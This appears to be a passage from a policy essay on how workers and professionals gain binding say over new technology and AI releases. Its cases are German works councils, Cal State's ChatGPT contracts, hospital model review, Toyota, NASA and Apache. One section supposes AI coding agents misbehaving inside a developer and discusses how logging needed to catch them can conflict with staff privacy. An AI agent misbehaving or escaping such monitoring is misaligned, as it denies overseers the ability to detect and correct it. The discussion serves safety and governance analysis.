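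Stronger rights come from individual contracts. The UC Berkeley Labor Center has collected technology clauses from many of them in an inventory, *Negotiating Tech*. Such clauses differ greatly in strength, as three well-known contracts show:

| Degree of voice | Contract | What the clause requires |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Las Vegas hotel and casino workers, 2023 | Advance notice of new technology that affects jobs |
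| Consultation | Hollywood screenwriters, 2023 | Studios discuss their use of generative AI with the union at least twice a year, if it asks |
| Joint decision | East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, 2018 | No semi-automated equipment until both sides agree on staffing and job protection |
| Outright limit | Hollywood screenwriters, 2023 | A studio may not require a writer to use AI |

The screenwriters' contract appears twice because unions often combine strong and weak clauses. Each writer can refuse to use AI in their own work, but studios can still use it elsewhere, and the writers have only a right to discuss the studios' general plans for AI.

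The dockworkers' clause comes closest to German co-determination. An employer might agree to such a clause because dockworkers can close ports, as they did for three days in October 2024. The screenwriters struck for 148 days before they got their AI terms. Germany settles such disputes through a chair with the deciding vote instead of a strike, which is probably much quicker each time. A contract won by a long strike may still save time later, because both sides know the rules.

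Air traffic controllers have less power to block new technology than their importance suggests. They can't legally strike, and federal labor law lets their agency choose whether to negotiate over the technology they use. The Federal Aviation Administration's experience with ERAM, its system for managing high-altitude traffic, suggests that an agency may regret leaving them out. It finished installing ERAM in 2015, more than four years late. Government auditors blamed software faults and too little early involvement by the people who would use it, among other things. Because the project had other problems, we can't tell how much time involving controllers earlier would have saved, but limited consultation did not make this deployment fast.

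### Does co-determination slow companies down?

On 2 September 2026, Germany's national employers' federation, the BDA, complained that co-determination was often sluggish and was dangerously slowing changes such as new work equipment. Its president, Rainer Dulger, argued that lost orders and delayed digitalisation would eventually lead to job losses. In urgent cases, the BDA wants employers to be able to make provisional decisions without waiting for the works council or a conciliation committee. The union IG Metall replied the next day that works councils protect employees' health and rights and should become stronger, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026).

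Figures on how long conciliation over AI takes would help settle this argument. The law firm Covington warns employers that such proceedings often cause substantial delays. But law firms see the disputes that go badly, because a council that approves a tool within two weeks has no reason to consult a lawyer.

Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) used a 2016 survey of German establishments to study whether works councils hinder digital technology. Establishments with a council had less of it overall. But where many employees did physically demanding work, councils were associated with more of it, presumably because they welcomed machines that reduced physical strain. So councils seem to be selective about technology, not simply opposed to it. The study measured how much of this technology establishments had, but not how long it took to introduce.

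Evidence on cause and effect is better for another German right, employees' seats on company boards. Until 1994, stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on their supervisory board. Germany then abolished the rule for smaller corporations founded after 10 August that year, but kept it for older ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after that date. If the change came abruptly, founders could hardly have timed their company's founding around it, so differences between the two groups probably come from the rule.

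Jäger and colleagues found that companies with employees on the board built up more capital. The employee seats did not lead to higher wages and had no clear effect on profitability. Economists had good reason to expect less investment at these companies, because owners who buy an expensive machine can't easily undo the purchase and may fear that workers with power will demand a share of the returns.

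But the other directors can outvote employees who hold only a third of the seats. The result shows that having employees on a board need not deter investment, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a works council that can delay a particular system until a committee decides. The union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung goes further in *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher*, claiming that companies with co-determination are more successful at digitalisation. Such companies also tend to be larger, so that comparison needs particular care.

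On balance, the fear that employees with legal power will stop companies from modernising looks exaggerated. But these findings are consistent with the narrower complaint that a company may lose months over one piece of software.

### Would deadlines solve the problem?

A fixed deadline is the obvious answer to the complaint about speed, and France shows that it can work alongside a binding right. The BDA wants deadlines too, but the important question is what happens when they expire.

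In France the employer can then go ahead. The BDA proposes something similar for German reorganisations, with the council able to check the decision afterwards. If Germany applied that rule to AI systems, the council's right of joint decision would become only a power to delay, and an employer could get its way by dragging out negotiations until the deadline. If instead the conciliation committee had to decide within ten days, and the system stayed off until then, employers would get a quick decision without employees losing their power.

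In its July 2026 programme, the German government said it wanted companies to introduce software and updates faster while respecting co-determination, and asked employers and unions for proposals on how to do this (Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026)). The wider talks were to produce results by mid-October. The law firm Orrick expected any change in the law only in the medium term (*German Government Reform Package* (2026)). By December, employers and unions had agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities, but not on the role of co-determination (*DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026)).

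Updates are particularly difficult because a council can't renegotiate every time a supplier changes its model. Suppose a French council had begun a two-month consultation with an expert on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. By the time the consultation ended, OpenAI would have updated two other models and released a third.

One solution is to agree on rules for a whole class of systems. The Bavarian employers' association has published a model agreement that uses the EU's broad legal definition of AI instead of naming products (vbw's *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026)). The insurer and its council might agree that any assistant may be updated without new talks as long as it records nothing more about individual clerks. They would then go through the slow negotiation only once, but the council would have to predict which changes will matter.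 An update that collects no new data can still make a model behave quite differently.

### How much of this would work at an AI developer?

These rights apply well when a hospital or insurer adopts AI, but they would give an AI developer's staff little say over a public release. If the works council at a developer's Munich office thought the next model was dangerous, it would have no right to co-determine the release, because releasing a model to customers doesn't monitor employees or change the rules of the office. Even if it had that right, German law could hardly bind managers launching the model in San Francisco.

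The council would have more power over internal use. If the company gave its Munich engineers an unreleased model as a coding agent and logged their work with it, the company would probably need the council's agreement. But the dispute would be about the logs, and once a conciliation committee had settled how long the company could keep them, the council could not use the same right to stop the model from helping to build its successor.

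Co-determination might make an AI company's internal use of agents less safe. To catch an agent misbehaving, the company needs detailed records of what the agent did and what its user asked for. Those records also reveal how the user works. A council doing its job might therefore ask the company to keep fewer of them, which would protect the engineers' privacy but make misbehavior harder for the safety team to catch. If the council and the company notice this conflict, they could agree that only people investigating serious alerts may open the records.

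These bodies would also not represent some of the people with the most influence over an AI model. German works councils do not represent executives, and the Bavarian model agreement excludes them. In Britain, a successful union drive at Google DeepMind would not by itself give staff a legal right to bargain over releases.

In the United States, AI researchers with a binding say over releases could lose their protected right to bargain collectively. Managers do not have that right, and the Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980) that the university's full-time professors were managers, largely because they effectively controlled academic matters such as courses and admissions. Later decisions have made it harder for universities to use this argument, but the more power an AI company gave its researchers over releases, the easier it would be for its lawyers to argue that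 they were managers.

A weak staff committee may itself be illegal in the United States. American law forbids employers to create or dominate an organisation that deals with them on behalf of employees about working conditions. Congress wanted to prevent sham unions, and in 1992 the National Labor Relations Board applied the rule to committees that the company Electromation had set up to discuss issues such as pay and absenteeism. A committee that discussed only whether a model was safe to release might well be legal. But if staff also used it to raise complaints about working hours, as they might under the garbage can model, the developer would have a reason to shut it down.

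## Do universities and hospitals let their professionals decide on AI tools?

Universities have mostly bought AI tools without giving professors a binding say. But some hospitals won't use a clinical AI tool until a committee that includes clinicians has approved it.

In December 2024 the AAUP invited 5,000 randomly chosen members to answer a survey on AI and other educational technology. About 500 members from nearly 200 campuses replied within two weeks. The resulting study, *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (July 2025), reports that 71 percent of respondents said administrators overwhelmingly led decisions and initiatives on AI.

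Only one in ten of those invited replied, and people unhappy about AI were probably more likely to reply. All the respondents also belonged to an organisation that campaigns for faculty power. The 71 percent figure is therefore rough, and the AAUP does not claim that it represents all academic workers. But it is consistent with the AAUP's 2021 survey, which found that faculty were losing authority over institution-wide decisions.

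The survey also showed how a university can end up using AI without anyone deciding to buy it. Only 15 percent of respondents said they had to use AI, but 81 percent said they had to use systems such as Canvas, which manages courses and includes predictive analytics. A committee that reviewed only new purchases would miss AI features that a supplier added to a product the university already had.

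### How California State University bought ChatGPT

California State University (CSU) has 22 campuses, more than 470,000 students and about 63,000 employees. Its professors asked for a role in AI policy long before the university bought any AI tools. The Academic Senate of the California State University (ASCSU), which represents faculty across the system, called for a working group on AI in 2019 and again in 2023, according to ASCSU's *Executive Summaries of Resolutions* (2026).

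The California State University (CSU) chancellor's office formed a generative AI committee in January 2024. It met five times that spring, a CSU official said in a presentation summarised by Citizen Portal. Students, provosts and technology managers took part, but the committee had only two faculty members, only one of whom served on the subcommittee on teaching and learning. In May 2024, the CSU Academic Senate's *Request for Additional Faculty Membership* (2024) asked for more faculty from a wider range of disciplines.

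In January 2025, California State University (CSU) signed an 18-month, $17 million contract with OpenAI for ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for educational institutions. It told its trustees later that month and the public in February. Katie Karroum, a vice president of the statewide student association, said nobody had consulted the association or even given it "a heads up", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026). Patrick Lin, a philosopher at the Cal Poly campus who studies technology ethics, told Mustang News that CSU's policies required formal faculty consultation and that none had taken place.

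The administration disagreed. Its chief information officer, Ed Clark, said CSU had evaluated and negotiated with several companies on the basis of the committee's recommendations. Both accounts could be true. A committee can recommend that a university get AI tools without seeing the contract, which may then surprise its members. Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) describes the contract as "no-bid", which is consistent with Clark's account if CSU compared offers without holding a formal competition.

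CSU had reasonable grounds for wanting a contract. Officials said that OpenAI was the cheapest option and that campuses and individuals had already been paying for their own accounts. A single contract gave everyone the same access and kept their conversations out of OpenAI's training data by default. The price CSU later agreed to, $13 million a year, works out to about $24 per student or employee. That saves money when people would otherwise have bought a subscription, but it is wasted on those who never use the service.

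A resolution in the name of the faculty senate at CSU Northridge supported appropriate uses of AI but objected to this purchase. It said CSU had spent scarce money "without substantial prior consultation" and had disrupted classes, including those of professors who already taught with competing AI products. It called on CSU to withdraw from the agreement, discuss AI openly, and buy any future tools through a competitive process. But a campus senate had no power over a contract that the chancellor's office had signed for the whole system.

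Other professors were more favourable. In May 2025 the systemwide senate (ASCSU), in *The Possible Use of AI in Instruction*, acknowledged the chancellor's "notable initiative" on AI. Faculty might well have approved the purchase if CSU had put it to a vote.

### The renewal

California State University (CSU) chancellor Mildred García told worried academic senators in 2025 that ChatGPT Edu was an 18-month pilot that CSU was monitoring, according to Cal State LA's *ASCSU Campus Report* (2025). The end of a pilot is an obvious time to ask professors what they think, and CSU surveyed more than 94,000 students and employees. Of the faculty, 52 percent said AI had a negative effect on their teaching. Among students, faculty and staff together, 64 percent said AI had a positive effect on their learning experience. The Los Angeles Times article *A year later, AI distrust leaves many divided* (2026)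 described the faculty as deeply divided.

Opponents organised too, and by March 2026 more than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni had signed a petition against renewal, according to *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). On 30 April the systemwide senate complained that administrators still outnumbered faculty and students on the teaching subcommittee, and asked for roughly equal numbers of each. It also asked to comment on suppliers' proposals before CSU chose one. It accepted that negotiations might have to stay confidential, so it suggested that officials share anonymised summaries. AI developers could use the same method to consult staff about a launch without revealing every detail of an unreleased model.

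Nineteen days later, professors learned that CSU was renewing the contract for three years at a total cost of $39 million (Lincoln and Kenney, 2026, *Paying the Costs of AI Centrism*). The annual price rose about 15 percent. CSU was facing $144 million in budget cuts at the time (Local News Matters, 2026). A spokesperson said the renewal followed an "ongoing and iterative process" that balanced innovation, risk and educational results.

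Some professors welcomed the contract. Nik Janos and Zach Justus of Chico State argued that without it, people would use less secure versions of the chatbot and expose sensitive data. Martha Lincoln, one of the petition's organisers, worried that CSU was implying the chatbot was safe for all its students when it might be very dangerous for a few.

A lack of time hardly explains why CSU consulted so little. A year passed between the committee's creation and the first contract, and everyone then knew that contract's end date for 18 months. Even a senate that met once every three months could have discussed the renewal five times. Faculty deliberation did not delay either purchase, because neither needed the faculty's agreement.

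### What the union can do

The California Faculty Association (CFA), the professors' union, demanded to bargain over the AI initiative when CSU announced it. On 13 March 2025 it filed a complaint with the state's labour relations board, arguing that CSU had broken the law by not bargaining first (CFA, *Unfair Practice Charge on A.I. Initiative Filed Against CSU Admin*). A hearing was due to continue on 23 July 2026, more than 16 months after the complaint. A judge would then propose a decision, which either side could appeal, according to CFA.

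The original contract had expired three weeks before that hearing date. A ruling for the union could still affect the renewed contract or future purchases, but it would come too late to stop the purchase that started the dispute. French works councils have an advantage because they can ask a court to suspend a tool during a dispute.

The union has also tried to win protections through its own contract. CFA's *Article X Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposed in June, would have allowed only humans to be a course's official instructor, barred CSU from using AI to evaluate professors, and normally protected people from discipline for using or refusing AI. It did not include a power to block purchases. CSU's July reply, *Memorandum of Understanding Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), kept management's right to "introduce, pilot, modify, or discontinue" AI systems and offered to bargain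 only over the effects.

Both sides agreed that professors should decide whether to use AI in their own courses. This gives each professor close to a full veto inside one classroom, but that veto is much less useful against a tool that every student has. A professor who bans ChatGPT from an essay assignment still has to work out who used it, and some have gone back to handwritten exams. In October 2026, students at San Diego State were calling on CSU to cancel the contract (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*).

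### One hour's notice

Much the same happened in November 2026 at the University of California (UC), a separate system. Its senate leaders wrote to the president on 30 October with concerns about a planned agreement with OpenAI, though they did not oppose AI or researchers' access to it. UC announced the deal on 19 November, and the senate learned of the final decision an hour beforehand, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). The deal runs for one year and costs $1.2 million.

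Susannah Scott, who chairs the senate's Academic Council, wrote to the president the next day that faculty disagreed about the deal's merits but were "united in our concern about the decision-making process." This is close to what Birnbaum's argument about fair procedure would predict. Professors could resent how UC had made the agreement whether they liked it or hated it, and UC now needs their help to put it into practice.

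UC's spokesperson promised to work with the senate on implementation, so faculty may still influence how campuses use the tools. A month earlier, the University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) had called for much more, arguing that AI "should be a matter of Senate authority".

### A committee with a veto

The AAUP's *Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education*, by Kresge, Rader and colleagues, proposes a board of faculty, staff and students, elected by the people they represent. The board would have access to every part of the buying process and could veto both the purchase and the deployment of AI tools. It would also have money to evaluate tools already in use, and the university would agree to withdraw any tool the board found harmful or unhelpful, or end the contract.

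The AAUP's own study is more cautious than the guide. It recommends a similar committee that could "meaningfully challenge" decisions, which might mean only a right to complain and get an answer. The guide is for local unions preparing to bargain, and negotiators often start by asking for more than they expect to get.

At CSU, such a board could have refused to approve the first contract until its members had read it. The power to end a contract would have mattered even more at the renewal, when there was evidence from 18 months of use. To end a contract without paying for years of unwanted service, a university would need to negotiate a right to cancel before signing.

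The proposal has no deadline for the board's answer, though, and no way to override it. It also treats every tool alike, so the board could delay a spelling checker as long as it could delay a chatbot for half a million people. A president who agreed to the proposal would have to trust the board to set its own priorities.

That may be one reason existing agreements are weaker. None of the committee clauses that Kresge and colleagues quote from other unions' contracts gives staff a veto over a purchase. Many let a committee make recommendations, and the strongest call for decisions by consensus.

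At Miami University in Ohio, the administration and the faculty union reached a tentative agreement on AI that is a few sentences long. They would "meet and discuss" a process for reviewing AI's effects at their regular labour-management meetings. If a use of AI raised concerns, they would discuss those too, and either side could propose guidelines for the university to consider. The union could take violations to arbitration.

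Arbitration makes the duty to talk enforceable, a protection the CSU senate lacked. If Miami refused to discuss a new grading tool, an arbitrator could presumably order it to meet. But the university could listen, reject every proposal and keep the tool without breaking the agreement.

### How hospitals review AI

A hospital has a more urgent reason to check an AI tool, because a bad one can hurt a patient on the first day it is used. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from Epic, an electronic health records company, that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised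 alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Epic objected that the test left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. If so, hospitals that used it without checking it locally were taking a risk.

In early 2020, Covid-19 made fever a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis, and the model at Michigan's hospital began to produce spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital's clinical AI committee decommissioned the model that April. None of the university senates in the cases above could have withdrawn ChatGPT Edu.

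Duke Health in North Carolina has had a formal review process since January 2021. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) describe it in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models*. Reviewers with clinical, technical and managerial expertise check each model as it moves through four phases:

1. The team develops the model.
2. The model runs silently on current patients' data, and clinicians don't see its predictions.
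3. Some clinicians use it, and the team measures whether it helps.
4. The hospital deploys it generally and keeps monitoring it.

A model has to pass a checkpoint before it enters the next phase. By 2022 the reviewers were managing 52 models, but that number doesn't show how many they turned away.

Stanford Health Care's assessors examine whether an AI tool is fair, useful and reliable, and what it would cost. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) reports on assessments of six tools, two of which had moved on to planning and implementation. The other four were not necessarily rejected, since a hospital may also shelve a useful tool for lack of money.

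Hospitals publish much more about the stages of review than about how long each one takes. The silent phase is probably often the slowest, because its length depends on how fast evidence arrives. Suppose a model predicts a complication that affects 2 percent of patients, and the reviewers want to see at least 50 cases. They would need about 2,500 patients, which would take 25 weeks in a unit that admits 100 a week, however often the committee met. A developer with millions of daily users could observe 50 cases of an equally common problem within minutes, provided it knew what to look for. It therefore has less reason than a hospital to reject a trial period as too slow.

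Many hospitals do less than Duke or Stanford. In a national survey, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found that 61 percent of the hospitals using predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44 percent had tested them for bias.

### Expertise without elections

These bodies differ in who chooses the members as well as in what they can stop.

| Body | Who chooses the members | Can it stop a tool? |
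|---|---|---|
| CSU's generative AI committee | The chancellor's office | No, it makes recommendations |
| Miami's labour-management meetings | The university and the union | No, but the university must discuss concerns |
| The AAUP's model committee | Faculty, staff and students, by election | Yes, before purchase or afterwards |
| Duke's reviewers | The health system | Yes, at each checkpoint |

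Duke's is the only one of these bodies that both exists and can stop a tool, and management appoints its members. These facts are probably connected, because executives more readily give power to people they have picked. The reviewers know a lot about models and patients, but ward nurses did not elect them and can't replace them. Appointment by management also creates the same risk of capture as letting a university president select the members of a faculty senate.

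Nurses have won a separate role at some hospitals. One contract that Kresge and colleagues quote gives a nurses' committee the right to help select, design and test any new technology that affects nursing care. Like the committees in most such contracts, it can only recommend changes.

It is also easier to give a hospital committee power because its members can settle more disagreements with data. A few weeks of silent testing can show whether a sepsis model flags patients in time. Professors who disagree about whether ChatGPT helps students learn may be disagreeing about what learning is, which such a test would not resolve.

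### Does sorting by risk make review faster?

CSU bought its chatbot without waiting for faculty approval, while Duke requires its models to pass several checkpoints, so hospitals are not always faster than universities. Sorting tools by risk helps explain how a hospital can review dozens of models without an unmanageable backlog. For example, Duke's reviewers look harder at a new algorithm derived from patient data than at a score that doctors already accept as standard care.

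Most of the time saved comes from a shorter queue. Suppose a committee can complete two full reviews a month, and staff propose 100 tools a year. If every tool needs a full review, the committee finishes 24 and starts the next year with 76 waiting, which is more than three years' work. If 80 of the 100 are low-risk and a specialist can clear each within days, the committee has 20 full reviews to do and no backlog.

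Whether professionals get to decide on an AI tool depends on who sorts the tools by risk. If managers can label a tool low-risk, they can keep it away from the review committee. General-purpose AI is also hard to sort because one product has so many uses. ChatGPT Edu is low-risk when a student uses it to format a bibliography and high-risk when the same student asks it for help during a mental health crisis. Hospitals mostly avoided this problem with models that predicted a single thing. An AI developer releases the whole product at once, so it would have to sort by the most dangerous likely use or by how much the product has changed since the last version.

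### What if a committee never says no?

A committee that approves every proposed tool may be approving them without scrutiny, or it may have received only good proposals. If one in ten proposed tools deserved refusal and the committee always judged correctly, the chance of it approving 50 in a row would be 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5 percent. A run of 50 approvals would therefore suggest that either the committee is missing bad tools or something is removing them before it votes.

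The second explanation is quite possible. A team that knows the reviewers will ask for local test results may drop a weak model without submitting it, or fix it after a first conversation. The committee would then have binding authority but no refusals on record. Faculty senates may have a similar effect on deans who don't want to lose a public vote.

Outsiders could tell the two apart if hospitals published how many tools their teams withdrew, how many the committee approved only with conditions, and how many it later switched off.

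## How do fast-moving organisations let one person stop the work?

A hospital may watch an AI model for months before letting clinicians rely on it, but some organisations have only hours or seconds to decide. Toyota, NASA and the volunteers who write Apache software work to deadlines, yet all let one person hold up the work.

### Toyota's andon cord

A worker who notices a fault on a Toyota assembly line can pull the andon cord, a rope named after the Japanese word for lantern. Some plants use a button instead. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) describes the procedure:

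1. The worker pulls the cord, and a lamp on a signboard shows which station needs help.
2. The line keeps moving towards a fixed position, the point where one complete cycle of work ends.
3. A team leader hurries to the station and tries to solve the problem.
4. If the leader succeeds in time, the line never stops. Otherwise it stops at the fixed position.

The leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds and solves most problems within that time, according to Lean Blog (2026), which cites a handbook by Liker and Meier. Stopping at a fixed position also keeps the stations in step with each other. Buffers between segments of the line let the others keep running while one is stopped (Lean Blog, 2024), so Rosenbacke and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that any worker can stop "the whole factory".

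Workers pull the cord constantly, though sources disagree about how often. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report of 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and about two a week at Ford. Gemba Academy, a training company, cites the Kentucky plant's virtual tour for a figure of 5,000 pulls a day, more than ten times as many. The two Toyota figures may come from different years or count different things, and neither shows how often the line stopped.

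The higher figure, 5,000 pulls a day, helps explain why a pull doesn't stop the line at once. Gemba Academy says the plant built 2,000 vehicles a day, one every 55 seconds. That adds up to about 31 hours of running time a day, so the plant must have had more than one line. If every pull had stopped a line for ten seconds, the plant would have lost about 14 of those hours. Because most pulls lose no production time, Toyota can encourage workers to use the cord for small doubts.

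The system also needs someone who is free to respond. According to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026), a team leader's job is to be available, not to produce parts every second. When nobody needs help, the leader investigates what caused earlier calls for help. The testers who had doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update had nobody in that role.

### The launch poll, and how Challenger got past it

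Before a rocket launch, the flight director asks the controller at each station, such as guidance or propulsion, for a "go" or a "no-go". Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a controller who says "no-go" doesn't have to win an argument to hold the launch. Controllers answer only for their own systems, so the poll can take only a few minutes, but it relies on months of earlier work.

For the space shuttle, that work included a series of reviews. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and the certifications went up through NASA's levels of management. A day before launch, a team of senior managers met to deal with any unresolved issues. NASA followed this procedure for Challenger in January 1986, and all seven people on board still died.

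The cause was a joint in one of the booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals, called O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed what happened the day before:

| Time on 27 January | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:36 p.m. | Managers called off that day's launch because of high winds, then polled staff about launching the next morning. Nobody raised a concern about the boosters. |
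| 2:00 p.m. | The managers heard that temperatures would fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit. They discussed drains and fire suppression, but not the O-rings. |
| 2:30 p.m. | Engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, met in Utah because the forecast worried them. |
| 5:45 p.m. | Thiokol told managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center by telephone that it thought the launch should wait. |
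| 8:45 p.m. | In a second call, Thiokol's engineers presented their evidence. The company then asked for a private discussion. |

Thiokol initially advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Allan McDonald, its representative at the launch site, had wanted this to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision", and asked for Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, to be involved. The engineers persuaded Lund to recommend against flying. Lund then reversed the recommendation under pressure from NASA and Thiokol's management, according to the Online Ethics Center.

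Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, recalled that NASA accepted the new recommendation "without any probing discussion" and asked for a signed copy. The Online Ethics Center attributes the reversal partly to fear that Thiokol would lose its position as the only supplier of the boosters. It also notes that NASA had put the burden of proof on those who thought flying was risky, and Boisjoly lacked the hard data to meet it.

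The engineers' company withdrew their objection even though they never changed their minds, so nobody at NASA had to overrule a "no-go". A launch poll gives little protection if an objector's manager can change a "no" to a "yes" before it reaches the people taking the poll.

Stanley Reinartz, a manager at NASA's Marshall centre, told the commission that he had decided not to pass the objection to the next level. He had not understood the first call as a recommendation to delay, although his deputy, who was also on the call, had. Senior managers also did not clearly understand a warning from another contractor, Rockwell, that ice on the launch pad made launching unsafe. A plain "no-go" from either company would have been harder to misread.

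NASA had missed an earlier chance to stop the launch. Since 1982 it had classed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a formal constraint on launches because of damage to the O-rings. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and the most senior launch managers knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that these managers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

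### NASA's technical authority

In February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. Foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Investigators found that engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

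The investigators recommended a technical authority, independent of the shuttle programme, that would control the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA created such an authority and later reorganised it. It still pays the people in this role separately from the projects they check, and they can take a disagreement up their own chain of command to the head of the agency.

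Separate funding matters because a project manager who controls the testing budget can defeat an objection without overruling anyone, by declining to pay for the week of tests engineers need to support it. Separate reporting lines address what happened with the O-rings. Mulloy was responsible for getting boosters ready to fly and could also waive the constraint on flying them. Under the new arrangement, a manager in his position would have to request a waiver from someone whose career did not depend on the launch date.

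Rosenbacke and colleagues note that NASA sends code that could kill astronauts to a separate team with its own managers and budget. Similarly, an AI developer could have its board fund the safety testers directly and let only those testers waive a required test.

The technical authority does not have a full veto. Before the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" because more foam might come off the tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, approved the launch anyway, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials accepted this and did not appeal. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin judged the risk correctly. But this time the decision-maker knew about the objection, gave reasons for overriding it and was clearly responsible for the result.

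### Votes and silence at Apache

The Apache Software Foundation is a nonprofit whose volunteers produce free software, including a widely used web server. They live in many time zones and mostly discuss their work by email, so they can't poll a room. Each project has a management committee whose members cast the binding votes. The Apache Software Foundation uses different rules for different decisions:

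| Decision | What it needs to pass | What one member's "no" does |
|---|---|---|
| A change under "lazy consensus" | Nobody objects by a stated time | Stops the change while people discuss it |
| A change to the code, by formal vote | Three "yes" votes and no veto | Stops the change until the objector withdraws |
| A public release | At least three "yes" votes, and more "yes" than "no" | Counts as one vote against |

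Lazy consensus means silence counts as consent. A programmer might announce a bug fix and say it will go in after three days unless someone objects. In *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* (bimargulies, 2010), an Apache contributor writes that many projects use this method for routine decisions they can reverse. It saves time because nobody has to collect votes for a change that no one minds. Projects that require review before every code change can't use it for code.

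Formal votes at the Apache Software Foundation should generally stay open for at least 72 hours. A project can shorten a release vote in exceptional circumstances, such as a serious security flaw, but the foundation's *Release Policy* requires it to explain why in the email that calls the vote and to report this to the board. When one project closed a release vote early, Justin, writing on an Apache mailing list, suggested waiting the full 72 hours because other people had not had a chance to raise concerns.

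Apache's original 1995 rules had a stronger protection against false emergencies. Any member could declare an emergency to release a security fix quickly, but any other member could veto the declaration and send the fix back through the normal process, according to the Apache HTTP Server Project's now obsolete *Apache voting rules and guidelines*. During the pandemic, some university presidents both declared the emergency and decided what it allowed. A rule like Apache's would have let the faculty contest the declaration itself.

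In Apache projects, a veto on a code change is valid only if it comes with a technical reason, for instance that the change would open a security hole. Nobody can overrule a valid veto, so people who disagree have to persuade the objector or change the code. Vetoes seem to be rare, which limits the risk of deadlock. Carl (2011), who ran an Apache project, reported that about once every two years or more, a veto led to a debate. That is one person's impression, but Apache Incubator's *How decisions get made* also teaches new projects that vetoes are rare, and that people who use one to win an argument damage themselves.

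The veto has no time limit, which is a weakness. The Apache HTTP Server Project lists this among the unresolved questions in its current guidelines and suggests a limit of two weeks.

Apache's requirement that a veto have a technical reason would also have caused trouble for the GPT-4o testers. Their unease would not have been a valid veto, since they could not say what was wrong. It was closer to a vote of −0.5, one of the fractions Apache members sometimes use to show how strongly they feel. The foundation explains that vote as dislike from someone who "can't find any rational justification" for it. An AI developer would need to let such a doubt pause the work briefly while someone looks for the reason.

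### Why nobody can veto an Apache release

At Apache, one member can block a small code change but not a release, which seems odd because a release affects far more people. The difference goes back at least to 1995, when the rules included the line "a minority opinion cannot stop a public release". Apache's voting rules give no reason for it, but the rest of the process suggests some.

By the time of a release, members have already had the chance to veto each change in it. On the web server project, a vetoed change can't go into any release until the objector withdraws the veto. A veto on the whole release would give people a second chance to block changes they had already accepted. It would also let one person hold back dozens of useful changes, including security fixes, because of a dispute about one of them. Users keep their current version when either a change or a release is blocked,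 but a blocked release may also leave them with known security holes.

The rule is less harsh in practice. If someone finds a serious fault, the release manager usually cancels the vote. Apache Incubator tells new projects to prepare a corrected version and vote again, because each vote applies to only one version of the software. A justified objection may then delay the release only by the time it takes to fix the fault, plus another 72 hours.

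Apache also requires members to download the source code, build it and test it on their own computers before they cast a binding "yes" vote on the software. An executive at an AI company can approve a launch after reading a summary. If people had to repeat a few tests themselves before voting "yes", fewer would approve a model they had not examined, though nobody could repeat months of safety testing this way.

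An AI developer could give staff vetoes over separate changes, such as a new permission for agents or the removal of a safety filter, and use a less demanding rule for the release. That would work well when a danger comes from one identifiable change, but badly for the model itself, because training doesn't produce a list of changes that someone can read and reject. The danger may appear only when people test the finished model, after every earlier chance to veto has passed. So the case for letting a few objectors delay a release is stronger at an AI developer than at Apache.

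### What a fast "no" needs

The three systems share most of the features that let an objection bind without stopping work for long.

| Feature | Andon cord | Launch poll | Apache code veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow question | Is something wrong at this station? | Is my system ready? | Would this change harm the software? |
| Authority given in advance | Any worker on the line | The controller at each station | Members with binding votes |
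| Fixed deadline | The end of the work cycle | The planned launch time | Usually 72 hours for the vote, but none for ending a veto |
| Default if nobody resolves the objection | The line stops | The launch waits | The change stays out |
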